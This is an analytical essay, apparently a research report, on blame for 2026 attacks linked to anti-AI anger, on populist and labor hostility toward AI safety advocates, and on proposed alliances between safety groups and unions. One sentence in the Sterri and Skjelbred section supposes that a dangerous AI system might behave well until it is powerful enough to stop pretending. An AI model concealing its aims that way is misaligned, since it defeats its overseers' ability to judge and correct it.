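Populist politicians might also be blamed. *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly*, a machine-written news summary, describes a bipartisan group from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon as fueling public anxiety about AI, and immediately afterward mentions the Indianapolis shooting and the Altman firebombing. The writer Dave Karpf, also quoted by Naked Capitalism, expects OpenAI's lobbyists to label opposition to data centers "AI populism". A politician who had told a crowd that AI companies were robbing them would be easy to blame if someone in the crowd later attacked one of those companies.

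A union would be exposed to blame if the attacker belonged to it, and more so if he acted during a dispute. There is no recent example involving AI to show how much blame the union would receive.

Online admirers of violence are the most visible candidate for blame. Duffy reported for CNN, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, that after the firebombing one X user called the suspect and Luigi Mangione "heroes". Roytburg found that younger users on Instagram and TikTok mostly cheered, while older commentators mostly wished Altman well. An attacker angry about work would probably get at least as much applause, because low pay is a far more common complaint than fear of superintelligence. Critics could then blame the culture that celebrates such attacks. Safety advocates are not part of that culture and condemned the April violence at once.

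### Whom people blamed in 2026

Three incidents of 2026 had no known connection to extinction risk, and the firebombing serves as a comparison.

| Incident | What is known of the motive | Whom people blamed | Blame on safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firebombing of Altman's home (comparison) | Fear of extinction, from the suspect's writings | Safety advocates, the press, the AI industry, Altman himself | Yes, including PauseAI and Stop AI by name |
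| Shooting at Ron Gibson's home, Indianapolis | Opposition to a data center, from a note | Gibson, for supporting the project | None found |
| Gunfire near Altman's home two days after the firebombing | Unknown | The same targets as for the firebombing | Yes, in commentary that joined the two events |
| Warehouse fire, Ontario, California | Low pay, from the defendant's videos and texts | The defendant's hostility to his employer and to capitalism; low wages | None found |

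In Indianapolis, public officials blamed no group. Wu reports that the council president, Maggie Lewis, called the shooting an unacceptable escalation, Representative André Carson said nobody had the right to hurt people they disagree with, and the developer, Metrobloks, said it was shocked. One X user blamed Gibson, writing that someone had shot at him "because he supports poisoning the city with data centers" (IBTimes UK, *Home of US Politician Supporting Data Centres Shot*).

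The group that felt it had to defend itself was Protect Martindale-Brightwood, a neighborhood organization that opposed the data center. According to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*, it condemned the shooting, denied involvement and said the note at the door did not come from it. Its position was much like PauseAI's a few days later, because it shared a target and a slogan with the attacker and quickly said that it shared nothing else. This is good evidence for the view that suspicion goes to the group closest to the attacker's grievance. Opposition to data centers seems to have survived the shooting. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026) describes data centers as an issue in election campaigns against sitting councilors, months after local church organizers had warned Gibson and others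 to expect a fight.

The gunfire near Altman's home is evidence against the view, because people interpreted it by its location when no motive was known. Police reported no motive, but Schachtel blamed the doomers anyway. Roytburg noted that it was unclear whether the shooters had targeted Altman, but described how pundits responded to "the attacks", in the plural, by blaming Stop AI, the news media and Altman's own apocalyptic talk. Muir (2026), in *Why is everyone trying to kill Sam Altman*, counted the gunfire as an apparent second attempt on Altman's life, and the headline of TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* called it a "second home attack".

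The warehouse fire fits this view best. Prosecutors wrote that Chamel Abdulkarim set the fire because he was unhappy with "his employer, the economy, capitalism, and the government", according to the Los Angeles Times. TikTok users blamed stagnant wages and the cost of living. Nobody quoted in the article blamed an AI company, a union or a safety group.

Even here, some attention went to an outsider. Abdulkarim had compared himself to Mangione, whose lawyer complained in April about "repeated attempts to connect him to unrelated acts". But the Los Angeles Times report appeared months after the fire, so it is a poor guide to what people said in the first days, when careless accusations are most likely.

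### Where the view is weak

Three incidents are too few to settle the matter, and they differ in more than motive. Altman is one of the most famous people in technology, and the man accused of attacking him had posted on PauseAI's Discord server. Gibson is a city councilman, and Abdulkarim allegedly burned paper goods. Commentators may have left safety groups out of those two cases because the attackers had other grievances, or because neither case involved a famous victim or a suspect with a Discord history. The table lacks the most relevant case, a laid-off worker attacking an AI company, because no such attack is on record.

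People can also assign blame before anyone knows the motive. In the Altman case, the suspect carried a document explaining his reasons, and reporters found his online posts within days. The Indianapolis shooter left only a three-word note and has not been caught. If an attacker left a note like that at an AI laboratory, commentators would have weeks to guess at the motive, and people could keep believing a wrong guess after it was corrected.

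When a motive emerges, it may be mixed. In polling by David Shor, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, 80% of voters thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause widespread job loss, and 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. If both answers came from the same sample, at least 44% of voters held both views. Many angry workers would therefore have both fears. If an attacker wrote three pages about his layoff and one paragraph about extinction, the industry's defenders could quote that paragraph to blame AI safety advocates.

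Journalists add to the confusion when they put separate attacks into one story. The Week covers the firebombing, the gunfire and the Gibson shooting in a single paragraph. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Will Be Met With Violence* groups the Gibson shooting with the firebombing and the threats an anti-AI activist made in November 2025. Duffy recounts the shooting in a story that opens with safety groups distancing themselves from the Altman attack and says recent attacks represent a fringe of "the AI opposition movement". A reader could easily conclude that the Indianapolis gunman and PauseAI belong to one movement. Alex Hanna, who studies the social effects of AI, told Roytburg that the backlash has many causes, and that most people angry at AI are ordinary consumers who were promised something better.

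The most serious weakness of this view is that people with something at stake can ignore a motive they already know. The day after the firebombing, Altman called a New Yorker profile that questioned whether the public could trust him "incendiary" and said he had underestimated the power of words and narratives. The suspect had written about extinction, and nothing made public suggests that the profile influenced him. Karpf called this a textbook tactic. An attacker discredits any movement associated with him, so Altman was associating him with everyone who had voiced concerns. A company could connect an angry worker to PauseAI in the same way.

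### Judging critics by what they do

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an argument for distinguishing lawful critics from violent ones, whatever either group believes. It describes Pause AI and Stop AI as expressions of genuine public concern that do not necessarily lead anyone to radicalism. It also counts Anti-Tech Revolution as lawful, because the group wants to dismantle the whole technological system but by legal and nonviolent means. According to the institute's argument, officials who blur the line damage both policy and democratic debate. The historical example is the Luddites, who began breaking machines only after their attempts at negotiation and regulation had repeatedly failed.

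Lawful conduct is a better defense for safety advocates than the attacker's motive. Motive helps them only if the attacker turns out to have been angry about something else, and it would not have helped PauseAI in April. On the first day, before anyone knows why the attack happened, advocates can already show that their conduct was lawful.

Some people in the industry accept the distinction, at least in words. Jason Wolfe, the OpenAI researcher who had objected to lumping all critics together as doomers, changed his impression of Chris Lehane's remarks after reading them in full. According to Duffy, he told followers that Lehane had made clear there were legitimate reasons to have questions about AI.

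Others will reject it. Schachtel accepted that PauseAI and Stop AI sincerely condemned the violence, but he still blamed them because he objects to their beliefs. Good conduct doesn't answer that objection. However, his objection is about extinction, so he would need a different reason to blame them if the attacker had only wanted his job back.

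## The view that angry workers will treat safety advocates as part of the elite

An angry worker might turn on AI safety advocates because he sees them as the same sort of people who run the AI companies: well connected, comfortably paid and used to making decisions about his future without asking him. If commentators blame advocates for an attack, the advocates can point to their lawful conduct, but that defense won't persuade a worker who resents their social position.

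### People, elite and "AI populism"

Political scientists most often use Cas Mudde's 2004 definition of populism, which describes it as the view that society is divided into two hostile camps, a pure people and a corrupt elite, and that politics should carry out the people's will. The division is more moral than financial, so a policy researcher on a modest salary can count as elite because of who pays her and which officials take her calls, even though a billionaire can pass as a man of the people.

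Jasmine Sun, a journalist who writes a newsletter about AI, applied the idea to AI in *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026), published a few days after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home. She defines AI populism as a worldview that sees AI as an "elite political project to be resisted" and not only as a technology. People who hold it think out-of-touch billionaires are forcing AI on an unwilling public to cut staff and watch everyone more closely. Sun says they don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful to them or whether driverless taxis are somewhat safer. They may not care much about technical arguments that AI is dangerous either, since they object to who makes the decisions about it.

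AI's opponents may not see safety advocates as allies, even though the advocates also want to resist AI companies. Sun found that these opponents draw few distinctions among insiders. Many of the people she talks to group OpenAI and Anthropic together as "Big Tech", and only those who follow AI closely know how the two companies differ on policy. Someone who can't tell two rival companies apart may not distinguish a company's safety team from a nonprofit that wants the company to stop.

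Dee (2026), in *Fighting technology is futile*, accepts Sun's term but thinks the anger is older than AI and vaguer than any ideology. She calls it a "pulse of anti-modernity" that attackers express in whatever vocabulary they have picked up. Her examples include the Indianapolis shooting and the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, whose link to AI is hard to see. If she is right, people-versus-elite thinking is a poor predictor of whom the next attacker will target. She also doubts that most of the extremists are asking economic questions, which would mean few of them are labor militants.

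### What the charge rests on

Much of the safety field's money came from technology fortunes, and its largest donors have included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. Much of its money and talent came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, many of the field's best-known people still speak at effective altruism conferences and share the movement's donors, and the public can hardly tell the two apart. A former Biden official told Politico that people on the left in Washington think effective altruists "are the devil".

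The industry makes the same charge. Marc Andreessen, who called the safety movement an apocalypse cult, has described efforts to publicize AI risk as propaganda paid for by "unaccountable dark money". Venture capitalists and AI executives also fund political advocacy, through Leading the Future, which claims to have raised $140 million. Still, a worker could hear from both the left and the industry that safety advocates are a front for rich people.

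Staff also move between the safety field and the companies that safety advocates worry about. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. One of them, Richard Ngo, was then a governance researcher at OpenAI, had earlier worked at DeepMind, and has since become independent. The named participants also include two people at Google DeepMind and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who campaigns against both companies.

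Three of the 17 respondents in *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* complained that the field was too cozy with the big AI companies. Researchers at a company have a financial interest in its success, and their contracts may limit what they can say about it, in some cases for life. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI models can do, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect that something was going wrong. A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that few effective altruists start virology companies to contain pathogens better than their competitors, yet many work at AI laboratories for a similar reason.

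These remarks are useful because they come from people inside the field, but McLean warns against treating his interviews as a scientific survey. He chose respondents partly for their range of opinion. All of them accepted to some degree that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was available, although several respondents criticized it. If three people raise a complaint, the other fourteen may disagree or may never have discussed it.

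The respondents also complained that the field was too insular. For years its members worked mostly through private meetings with executives and policymakers, because they worried that publicity might start a race to build the systems they feared. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought their worries to a wide audience, but it also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer. The private approach produced a movement that few outsiders could join. Conor McGlynn, a doctoral candidate in public policy at Harvard, wrote in Compact that the prophets of AI risk "have built think tanks, not mass movements".

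Elmore condemned the hope of making AI safe through "elite shady back-room deals", such as getting the right people into powerful jobs at AI companies. A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* replied that the plan sounds much less shady if you describe it as building a safety-focused culture at the companies that will develop the most capable AI. The reply is fair to the people involved, most of whom probably meant well, but it would not reassure a warehouse worker, who has no part in the plan either way.

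Ngo told McLean that the field relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals. He said an outside observer finds it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations" when they tend to produce the same results as deliberate power-seeking. Because outsiders can't see whether advocates are sincere, advocates would have to show it by doing things that people seeking power would not do, such as letting others make decisions.

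Warnings from company chiefs add to the confusion. According to jasmi.news, AI's opponents see Altman as a liar and, to a lesser extent, Dario Amodei of Anthropic as two-faced, because he frets about workers while profiting from their replacements. In August 2026 Amodei wrote that AI leaders' warnings were not the main cause of the public's negative view of AI. He described a "crisis of trust", in which ordinary people always suspect that companies, governments and the technology industry have found a new way to cheat them. This is close to Sun's account of AI populism. If Amodei is right, warnings from the head of a leading AI company may do little for the reputation of other people who call for caution, and may make caution sound like a corporate position.

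At least one progressive journalist has already described a group that lobbies for AI regulation as pro-industry. In The American Prospect in September, the investigative reporter Daniel Boguslaw wrote about "AI's boosters like Americans for Responsible Innovation", a group led by the former congressman Brad Carson that campaigns in Washington for regulation of advanced AI. Boguslaw objected to its request that the Trump administration treat AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity, because he feared that companies could then brand their opponents as extremists. Readers who knew the group only from his article would take it for an industry lobby.

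### Extinction talk and present harm

The left has complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from workers for at least as long as the safety movement has been famous. When the Future of Life Institute published its 2023 letter calling for a pause, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that it dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored existing harms, including the exploitation of workers. In a 2025 passage quoted by Transformer, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, similarly argued that the dominant AI safety discourse mainly serves technological institutions and rich countries, often at the expense of people on the margins. Transformer gives the example of content moderators in Nairobi, who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour.

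Sun gives a smaller example from early 2025, when she told people who worked on AI safety that she was interested in AI's effects on labor. One answered, "I don't worry much about short-term harms." An illustrator who had just lost her clients would find that remark hard to forgive. Dee suggests a reason for this deep difference in priorities. She thinks that for most young Americans the worst outcome, worse than everyone dying, is that everyone lives but the job they trained for has gone, nobody will tell them why, and the billionaires have bunkers.

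The complaint that safety advocates long neglected workers is well supported, and some of McLean's respondents said the field had been too quick to dismiss researchers who study AI's present harms. The claim that extinction talk took attention or legislation away from workers is harder to establish. It would require showing that lawmakers would otherwise have passed the labor protections unions wanted, and none of these critics gives an example of a bill lost that way. But the neglect alone may be enough for angry workers to see safety advocates as part of the elite. If the proposal that advocates should let automation hurt workers so that workers will mobilize became widely known, it would damage the movement more than any list of its donors.

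### From dislike to attack

Some angry workers would therefore probably dislike safety advocates. Dislike can make a union refuse to sign a letter or a crowd boo a speaker, but it doesn't necessarily lead to violence. People dislike management consultants and pharmaceutical lobbyists without attacking them. An attacker usually has to know that the target exists, and to believe that it is responsible for his trouble or that harming it will achieve something.

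In 2026, attackers and people making threats mostly targeted those who run, finance or house AI: AI chiefs and investors, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, the Indianapolis councilman and, most often in online threats, data centers. Smaller companies drew hostility too. Passersby shout about rents and water at a San Francisco cafe run by Corgi, an AI insurance company with about 200 employees, and someone vandalized the company's shuttle bus.

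None of these targets is a safety advocacy group. The closest is Mila, where vandals smashed windows even though its founder warns that AI could cause human extinction. In the only assault on an advocate among the known cases, Sam Kirchner attacked a fellow member of Stop AI.

The absence of advocacy groups from these cases is weak evidence that the groups are safe, because the people who track threats have focused on other targets. Liferaft, a firm that scans social media and the dark web on behalf of large companies, found that digital threats against AI chiefs and data centers rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026 before declining somewhat in June. That count would not include a threat emailed to a small nonprofit. Journalists have relied on police records about the best-known companies.

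The Corgi and Mila cases suggest another risk, mistaken identity. Corgi sells insurance, but the people shouting outside its cafe blame it for rising rents. An attacker who knows that little about his target might not notice that an office with "AI" on its door belongs to people who want to stop the technology.

### Threats against a safety-minded company

Anthropic presents itself as the responsible alternative to OpenAI, which makes it the closest test of whether a reputation for caution protects anyone. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (July 2026) reports that a man slipped into the company's lobby on 15 April behind an employee with a badge. He showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it and said that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence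 or an arrest.

The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat to skin employees' children. He called it punishment for the theft of his work. Police classed the post as a terroristic threat but made no arrest, and the man said he did not want to hurt anyone. In June, an Oklahoma man who wanted a refund and could not reach a human wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol.

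In a later case, a user told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic reported this to San Francisco police, who did not arrest him. The man told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?*, from the French technology site Clubic, dates the message to 14 August and the police report to five days later. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* puts the police report in the previous year.

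Anthropic's reputation did not stop these people, but it doesn't seem to have provoked them either. The reports mention a refund and stolen work but no complaints about the company's warnings of catastrophe. The job applicant comes closest to labor militancy because he was angry about his work, although his exact grievance is unclear. Anthropic is also a poor stand-in for PauseAI because it hires people, sells a product and owes refunds, which gives strangers reasons for anger that a protest group would not.

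The Journal also quotes Bonnie Kate Wolf, a Seattle designer who lost her job at Pinterest as the company embraced AI, on whom she considers the elite. Before Pinterest closed her accounts, she posted a message in an office chat channel urging colleagues to remember the people AI was replacing and to "RESIST", and hundreds answered with hearts or raised fists. She told the Journal that executives seem to accept job losses because there is so much money to make, and that "people in power want to be kings". She was talking about bosses, and her remarks don't naturally extend to people who write papers about runaway AI. Wolf is one person and attacked nobody, but blaming executives is the obvious conclusion for a worker to reach.

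### Reports that Anthropic tracks activists

Anthropic's response to the threats has made it harder to see safety advocates and AI companies as one elite. On 9 September Boguslaw reported, based on job postings and a podcast interview, that the company was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. In the podcast, a security manager said that Samdesk, a risk-detection firm, had warned the company when organizers moved a protest earlier. With about an hour's notice, the team sent an executive by another route and through a hotel's service entrance.

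An August job posting for an intelligence specialist, paying $180,000 to $230,000, listed activism as a threat to track, alongside terrorism, crime and hostile states. Another security manager said on the podcast that the goal was to move from reacting to threats toward "proactive and predictive and preventative" work. Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach, but the phrase does not appear in the remarks he quotes.

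Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's request for comment. It replied after publication, according to the Italian report *Anthropic nella bufera*, from TecnoAndroid. The company denied that it was building a predictive system to surveil activists and said it had never claimed to be. It described ordinary physical security, of the kind any large employer has, and said activism was only one of many risk categories that such a team watches.

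The two accounts agree that the company watches for protests near its staff but differ about why. Steering an executive around a demonstration is routine, but listing activism beside terrorism in a job posting is more troubling, because peaceful protesters have no way to know which of the two the company considers them. However, the reports to police that Boguslaw describes concern threats, and he names no advocacy group that the company reported. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said that companies face liability if they ignore a real threat, so as the public comes to hate them more, they will report some people whom the police shouldn't be targeting.

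Safety advocates protest outside Anthropic's office, where its security staff would notice them, which makes it harder to call them the company's allies. But the same article shows how quickly a labor dispute could reach a safety-minded company. Security guards at OpenAI and Anthropic had just authorized a strike over stalled pay talks, and their union's president asked who could survive in San Francisco on $22 an hour. Anthropic emailed its staff that it was best to work from home. If a safety group praised Anthropic during such a dispute, it would seem to the guards to have taken the company's side.

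### How anti-technology extremists see reformers

Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, gave a clear argument for why an enemy of technology might despise people who want to make it safe. In *Industrial Society and Its Future*, the manifesto that The Washington Post printed in 1995, he argued that the industrial system can't be reformed in a way that preserves human freedom, because the good parts of technology depend on the bad ones. Modern medicine, for example, needs the whole of advanced industry behind it, so a society can't keep the medicine and drop the rest. Kaczynski wanted a revolution instead of reform, and anyone who accepts his argument will see reformers as prolonging the system.

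Most safety advocates hope to get the benefits of advanced AI without the danger once scientists know how to control it. Kaczynski thought this was impossible. He would presumably also have rejected Stop AI's proposed permanent ban, because it would leave the rest of industry running. He thought a revolutionary movement should exclude leftists, whom he accused of taking up causes to satisfy their own need for power, so he would have rejected union organizers and campaigners for social justice as well as safety researchers.

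Kaczynski despised reformers, but he mostly targeted people who built, sold or promoted the things he hated. His bombs hit university scientists, a computer store owner, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist, among others. He was also not a labor militant. A worker who wants his job back wants a change within the system, so he has no reason to see reform as a betrayal, as Kaczynski did.

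The suspect in the Altman case saw the safety movement's best-known writers as on the people's side. He used populist language about AI executives, writing that they were "almost nothing like you" and were gambling with readers' children's lives, according to jasmi.news. But he recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book to his Instagram followers, as Dee reports. Since he feared extinction more than unemployment, his view is weak evidence of how a laid-off worker would see those writers.

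### Reasons to doubt that workers would include them

Most people have never heard of AI safety groups. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded an accelerator for people who make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that outside Silicon Valley and Washington the usual response is "Who are you guys?" This obscurity protects the groups for now, because workers can't resent organizations they don't know about and an attacker who wanted attention would choose a more famous target. The groups will lose that protection if they succeed in reaching the public, and many workers may first hear of a safety group in an article by one of its critics.

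People who spend their careers attacking elites have also been willing to meet safety advocates. In February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. Unions have signed statements with safety groups. Neither fact shows what an angry worker with no union would think, but such a worker may care more about a populist leader's approval than about who funds a researcher. Even Anton Leicht, who defends expert-led policy, accepts that there is a large gap in understanding between people who consider themselves insiders and everyone else.

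The charge of being part of the elite is much more plausible against policy institutes with wealthy donors, former company staff and regular access to officials than against PauseAI and Stop AI, which openly oppose the companies in street protests. In March 2026, Elmore and Soares spoke at the Stop the AI Race rally outside Anthropic's office. Transformer counted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, with signs such as "IT'S SMART ENOUGH". AI-generated coverage of the rally instead showed a dense crowd and a woman shouting into a megaphone in front of a banner that read "SAVE OUR JOBS".

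## The case for an alliance between safety groups and labor

A large union can bring out more people from one hospital or warehouse than came to the Stop the AI Race rally. Some safety advocates think they will never get laws against dangerous AI without that kind of support, but they disagree about how to respond to job losses from AI. One proposal is to let the losses come quickly, so that workers revolt and demand a ban. The other is to help workers resist the losses now and build a common campaign from that resistance.

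### Letting job losses provoke a revolt

The first proposal, in Sterri and Skjelbred's *Automation and its Discontents* (2025), is also the most developed argument for any alliance with labor. It begins with a claim by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that humanity may need a permanent ban on research into advanced AI to survive. Governments would have to pass the ban and keep enforcing it while investors looked for ways around it, so it would need lasting support from a large part of the public. Cappelen and his colleagues thought AI accidents could create that support, and suggested that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them as warnings than to work on preventing them.

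Sterri and Skjelbred object to this on ethical grounds and also doubt that it would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a glitch that engineers can fix, and a near-catastrophe might come too late for anyone to control the technology. There may be no warning at all if a dangerous system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending.

Extensive job losses would be harder to explain away. People who lose work need time to find another job, and more time to retrain if their skills are obsolete. Some may not retrain, because they expect AI to take the next job before they have learned to do it. Sterri and Skjelbred expect widespread anger and radicalization, as in the Luddite rebellion. Labor movements could turn that anger into a campaign and coordinate it across borders better than safety organizations, which Sterri and Skjelbred describe as a small elite. Employers'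 associations and small businesses might join if rapid automation threatened their finances. The public might then decide to freeze AI to prevent further job losses, and the freeze would incidentally protect everyone from extinction.

The argument depends on AI replacing workers quickly. If it replaces them gradually, new kinds of work will absorb some of them, and those in power can quiet the rest with small concessions. Workers who lose their jobs one at a time may also blame themselves for not learning new skills, and never think of themselves as having a common cause.

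Sterri and Skjelbred write, "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." They therefore suggest that, in the short run, safety advocates might support policies that speed up automation and oppose those that slow it or soften its effects, such as labor protections, taxes on AI deployment and income transfers like a universal basic income.

So far the losses look more like the gradual kind. Sterri and Skjelbred cite *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* as a sign that the process is arguably under way, but the employment decline in that study was concentrated among the youngest workers. A graduate who never gets hired has no workplace to organize and may well blame herself. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that businesses have been slow to adopt AI, and take this as a reason to push harder for automation.

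Slow adoption also strengthens an objection they discuss, that dangerous AI will arrive before mass unemployment does. They reply that investors will stop funding more powerful models unless earlier ones make money, so AI should spread through workplaces first. But they also say that current models could already partly replace people in much knowledge work and that most firms have not used them that way. Laboratories have evidently raised money for new models before businesses made full use of existing ones.

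Even a sudden shock might not produce the ban safety advocates want. Sterri and Skjelbred think a ban on deploying AI that still allowed research would be a temporary victory, because investors could keep funding research until the ban lapsed, and companies would then release much more powerful systems all at once. Yet almost everything unions have asked for concerns deployment. Workers who won a ban on replacing staff with AI would have little reason to keep marching for a ban on research, and governments could settle the dispute without banning research.

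### The dangers Sterri and Skjelbred admit

Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that fast-rising unemployment, especially among educated people, could increase the number of skilled people willing to use AI to commit atrocities. It could also set off a fascist or authoritarian backlash, which would make the international cooperation needed for a ban less likely, and raise tensions between countries, increasing the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Their plan depends on enough automation to alarm workers without causing society to collapse into chaos or dictatorship. They think that balance may not be hard to find for now, because adoption is slow.

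The plan would also harm the workers whose support it needs. Sterri and Skjelbred call it ethically dubious at the very least, but better than allowing accidents, because people generally accept that a firm may replace workers with machines if it gives notice and follows basic procedures. The comparison is weak because, as Sterri and Skjelbred say, people accept automation largely because almost everyone gains from it in the long run. Under their plan, advocates would welcome the harm because it angers workers, and would then use that anger to stop much of the long-run gain.

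Sterri and Skjelbred leave the hardest problem open. Workers would not follow organizers who had done nothing to prevent their layoffs, so the safety community would have to divide the work. Some members would speed up automation and provoke the backlash, while others befriended labor groups and steered the backlash toward a ban. The plan would fail if workers learned of the arrangement, and Sterri and Skjelbred don't know whether the two groups could coordinate without being found out. Their paper is published, so any union official can already read about the plan. There is no sign that a safety group has adopted it, but an opponent could quote it against a group that had only ever signed a union's letter.

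Their list of dangers omits attacks on AI companies and blame for safety advocates, although they count on radicalization and their historical example is a movement that broke machines. If safety advocates had helped speed up layoffs and a laid-off worker then set fire to a laboratory, the advocates could no longer say they had nothing to do with his grievance.

### Helping workers now

Alex McCoy, who builds coalitions on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, wants an alliance that doesn't depend on people being harmed first. He told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and political influence unless it allies with larger constituencies. In his view, concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers will bring hundreds of people to a protest, while conversations about extinction among rich technology workers won't. He calls these concerns symptoms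 of a deeper problem, a small set of billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody, and he thinks people who campaign against extinction are fighting the same problem from another angle. Anton Leicht, who defends expert-led policy, expects such a movement to lose sight of extinction.

John Sherman spent decades in television and video production before an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky turned him into a campaigner. He now runs the AI Risk Network, and although his main concern is extinction, he says safety advocates should actively take up people's other worries about AI. "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination," he told Transformer. He imagines a family in Ohio in which the father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data center is going up behind the local school, and a daughter wants to leave college and work in construction.

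A poll by the research group Seismic supports his premise that the fear of extinction alone won't mobilize many people. Extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Unions can also reach people who have never heard of a safety institute. In a survey published by the AFL-CIO, unions were the only institution that more people trusted than distrusted to protect them from AI at work, by a margin of 26 points. The federation has an interest in that result, and because it concerns the workplace, unions may be less persuasive about runaway AI.

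Unlike the plan to let workers feel the pain of layoffs, McCoy's and Sherman's approach could still work if it became public. A union leader might not like hearing that jobs are a side issue, but he would not learn that his allies had wanted his members laid off.

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Position*, go further and treat the future of work as a main concern of AI safety. Their paper for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, argues that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be that it disrupts people's agency and economic dignity at work. They cite a study that found 21% fewer job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT's release, and 17% fewer for making images after image generators appeared.

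They connect these losses to catastrophe in two ways. First, people have some control over society because it needs their labor, so a society that no longer needs it could slip out of their control even without an AI takeover. Second, they draw on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as an AI takeover, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken institutions until they fail. If an accumulative catastrophe is possible, protecting workers is a way to prevent catastrophe. This is a better basis for an alliance than asking workers to care about somebody else's issue, but safety advocates would have to accept that gradual damage could be as serious as a takeover, and many of them joined the field because they were worried about a takeover.

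Hazra and colleagues' first recommendation is for governments to expand unemployment insurance, social safety nets and retraining, the kind of policies Sterri and Skjelbred fear would keep workers quiet. They also propose royalties for people whose work trains AI models, compulsory watermarks on AI-generated content, and a seat for workers when governments write the rules. But they are unlikely allies for a group that wants AI development to stop. They doubt that slowing progress would work, because development could move elsewhere, and they want researchers to publish their training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make a model run). Anyone can copy and run a model once its weights are public, which makes the off-switch that safety advocates want very hard to enforce.

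### What they have done together

The first big test of an alliance was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that aimed to prevent catastrophes and had no provision against job losses. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and would have required their developers to guard against disasters such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and an economic-justice organization sponsored it. In June, a California Assembly analysis listed only one union among the bill's registered supporters, the state council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which has nearly two million members nationally.

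By September, the sponsors of SB 1047 (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) could name several more labor supporters. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the food workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions. SAG-AFTRA had never before backed an AI bill outside its own industry, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*.

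The actors had their own reasons for supporting the bill. In a letter reported in *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024), SAG-AFTRA told the governor that it knew the dangers of AI "all too well" from what had happened to its members. More than 125 performers, directors and other entertainment figures, including the union's president and 12 members of its national board, signed a separate letter saying the bill was "not about protecting artists" but about everyone. The comedian Adam Conover's endorsement suggests that people can support a law meant to prevent extinction without fearing extinction themselves. He called much of the talk of a robot uprising "fluff", but he backed the bill because he thought the billionaires who run the industry were causing real risks.

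Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, noting in the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Earlier that month he had signed two bills on digital copies of performers that SAG-AFTRA had championed. A person in touch with the letter's signers told The Verge that some felt Newsom had "played them". The episode shows how easily a politician can divide the partners by giving labor what it wants and safety groups nothing. But the performers sent their letter after he had signed those bills, so at least some of them cared about more than their contracts.

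The second joint effort began in January 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, invited conservatives, progressives, religious leaders and labor representatives to a meeting in New Orleans to agree on common principles. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) announced the resulting principles for the institute on 4 March. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA endorsed them, as did PauseAI, ControlAI, Humans First and Sherman's network. The individual endorsers range from Steve Bannon to Ralph Nader and include Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

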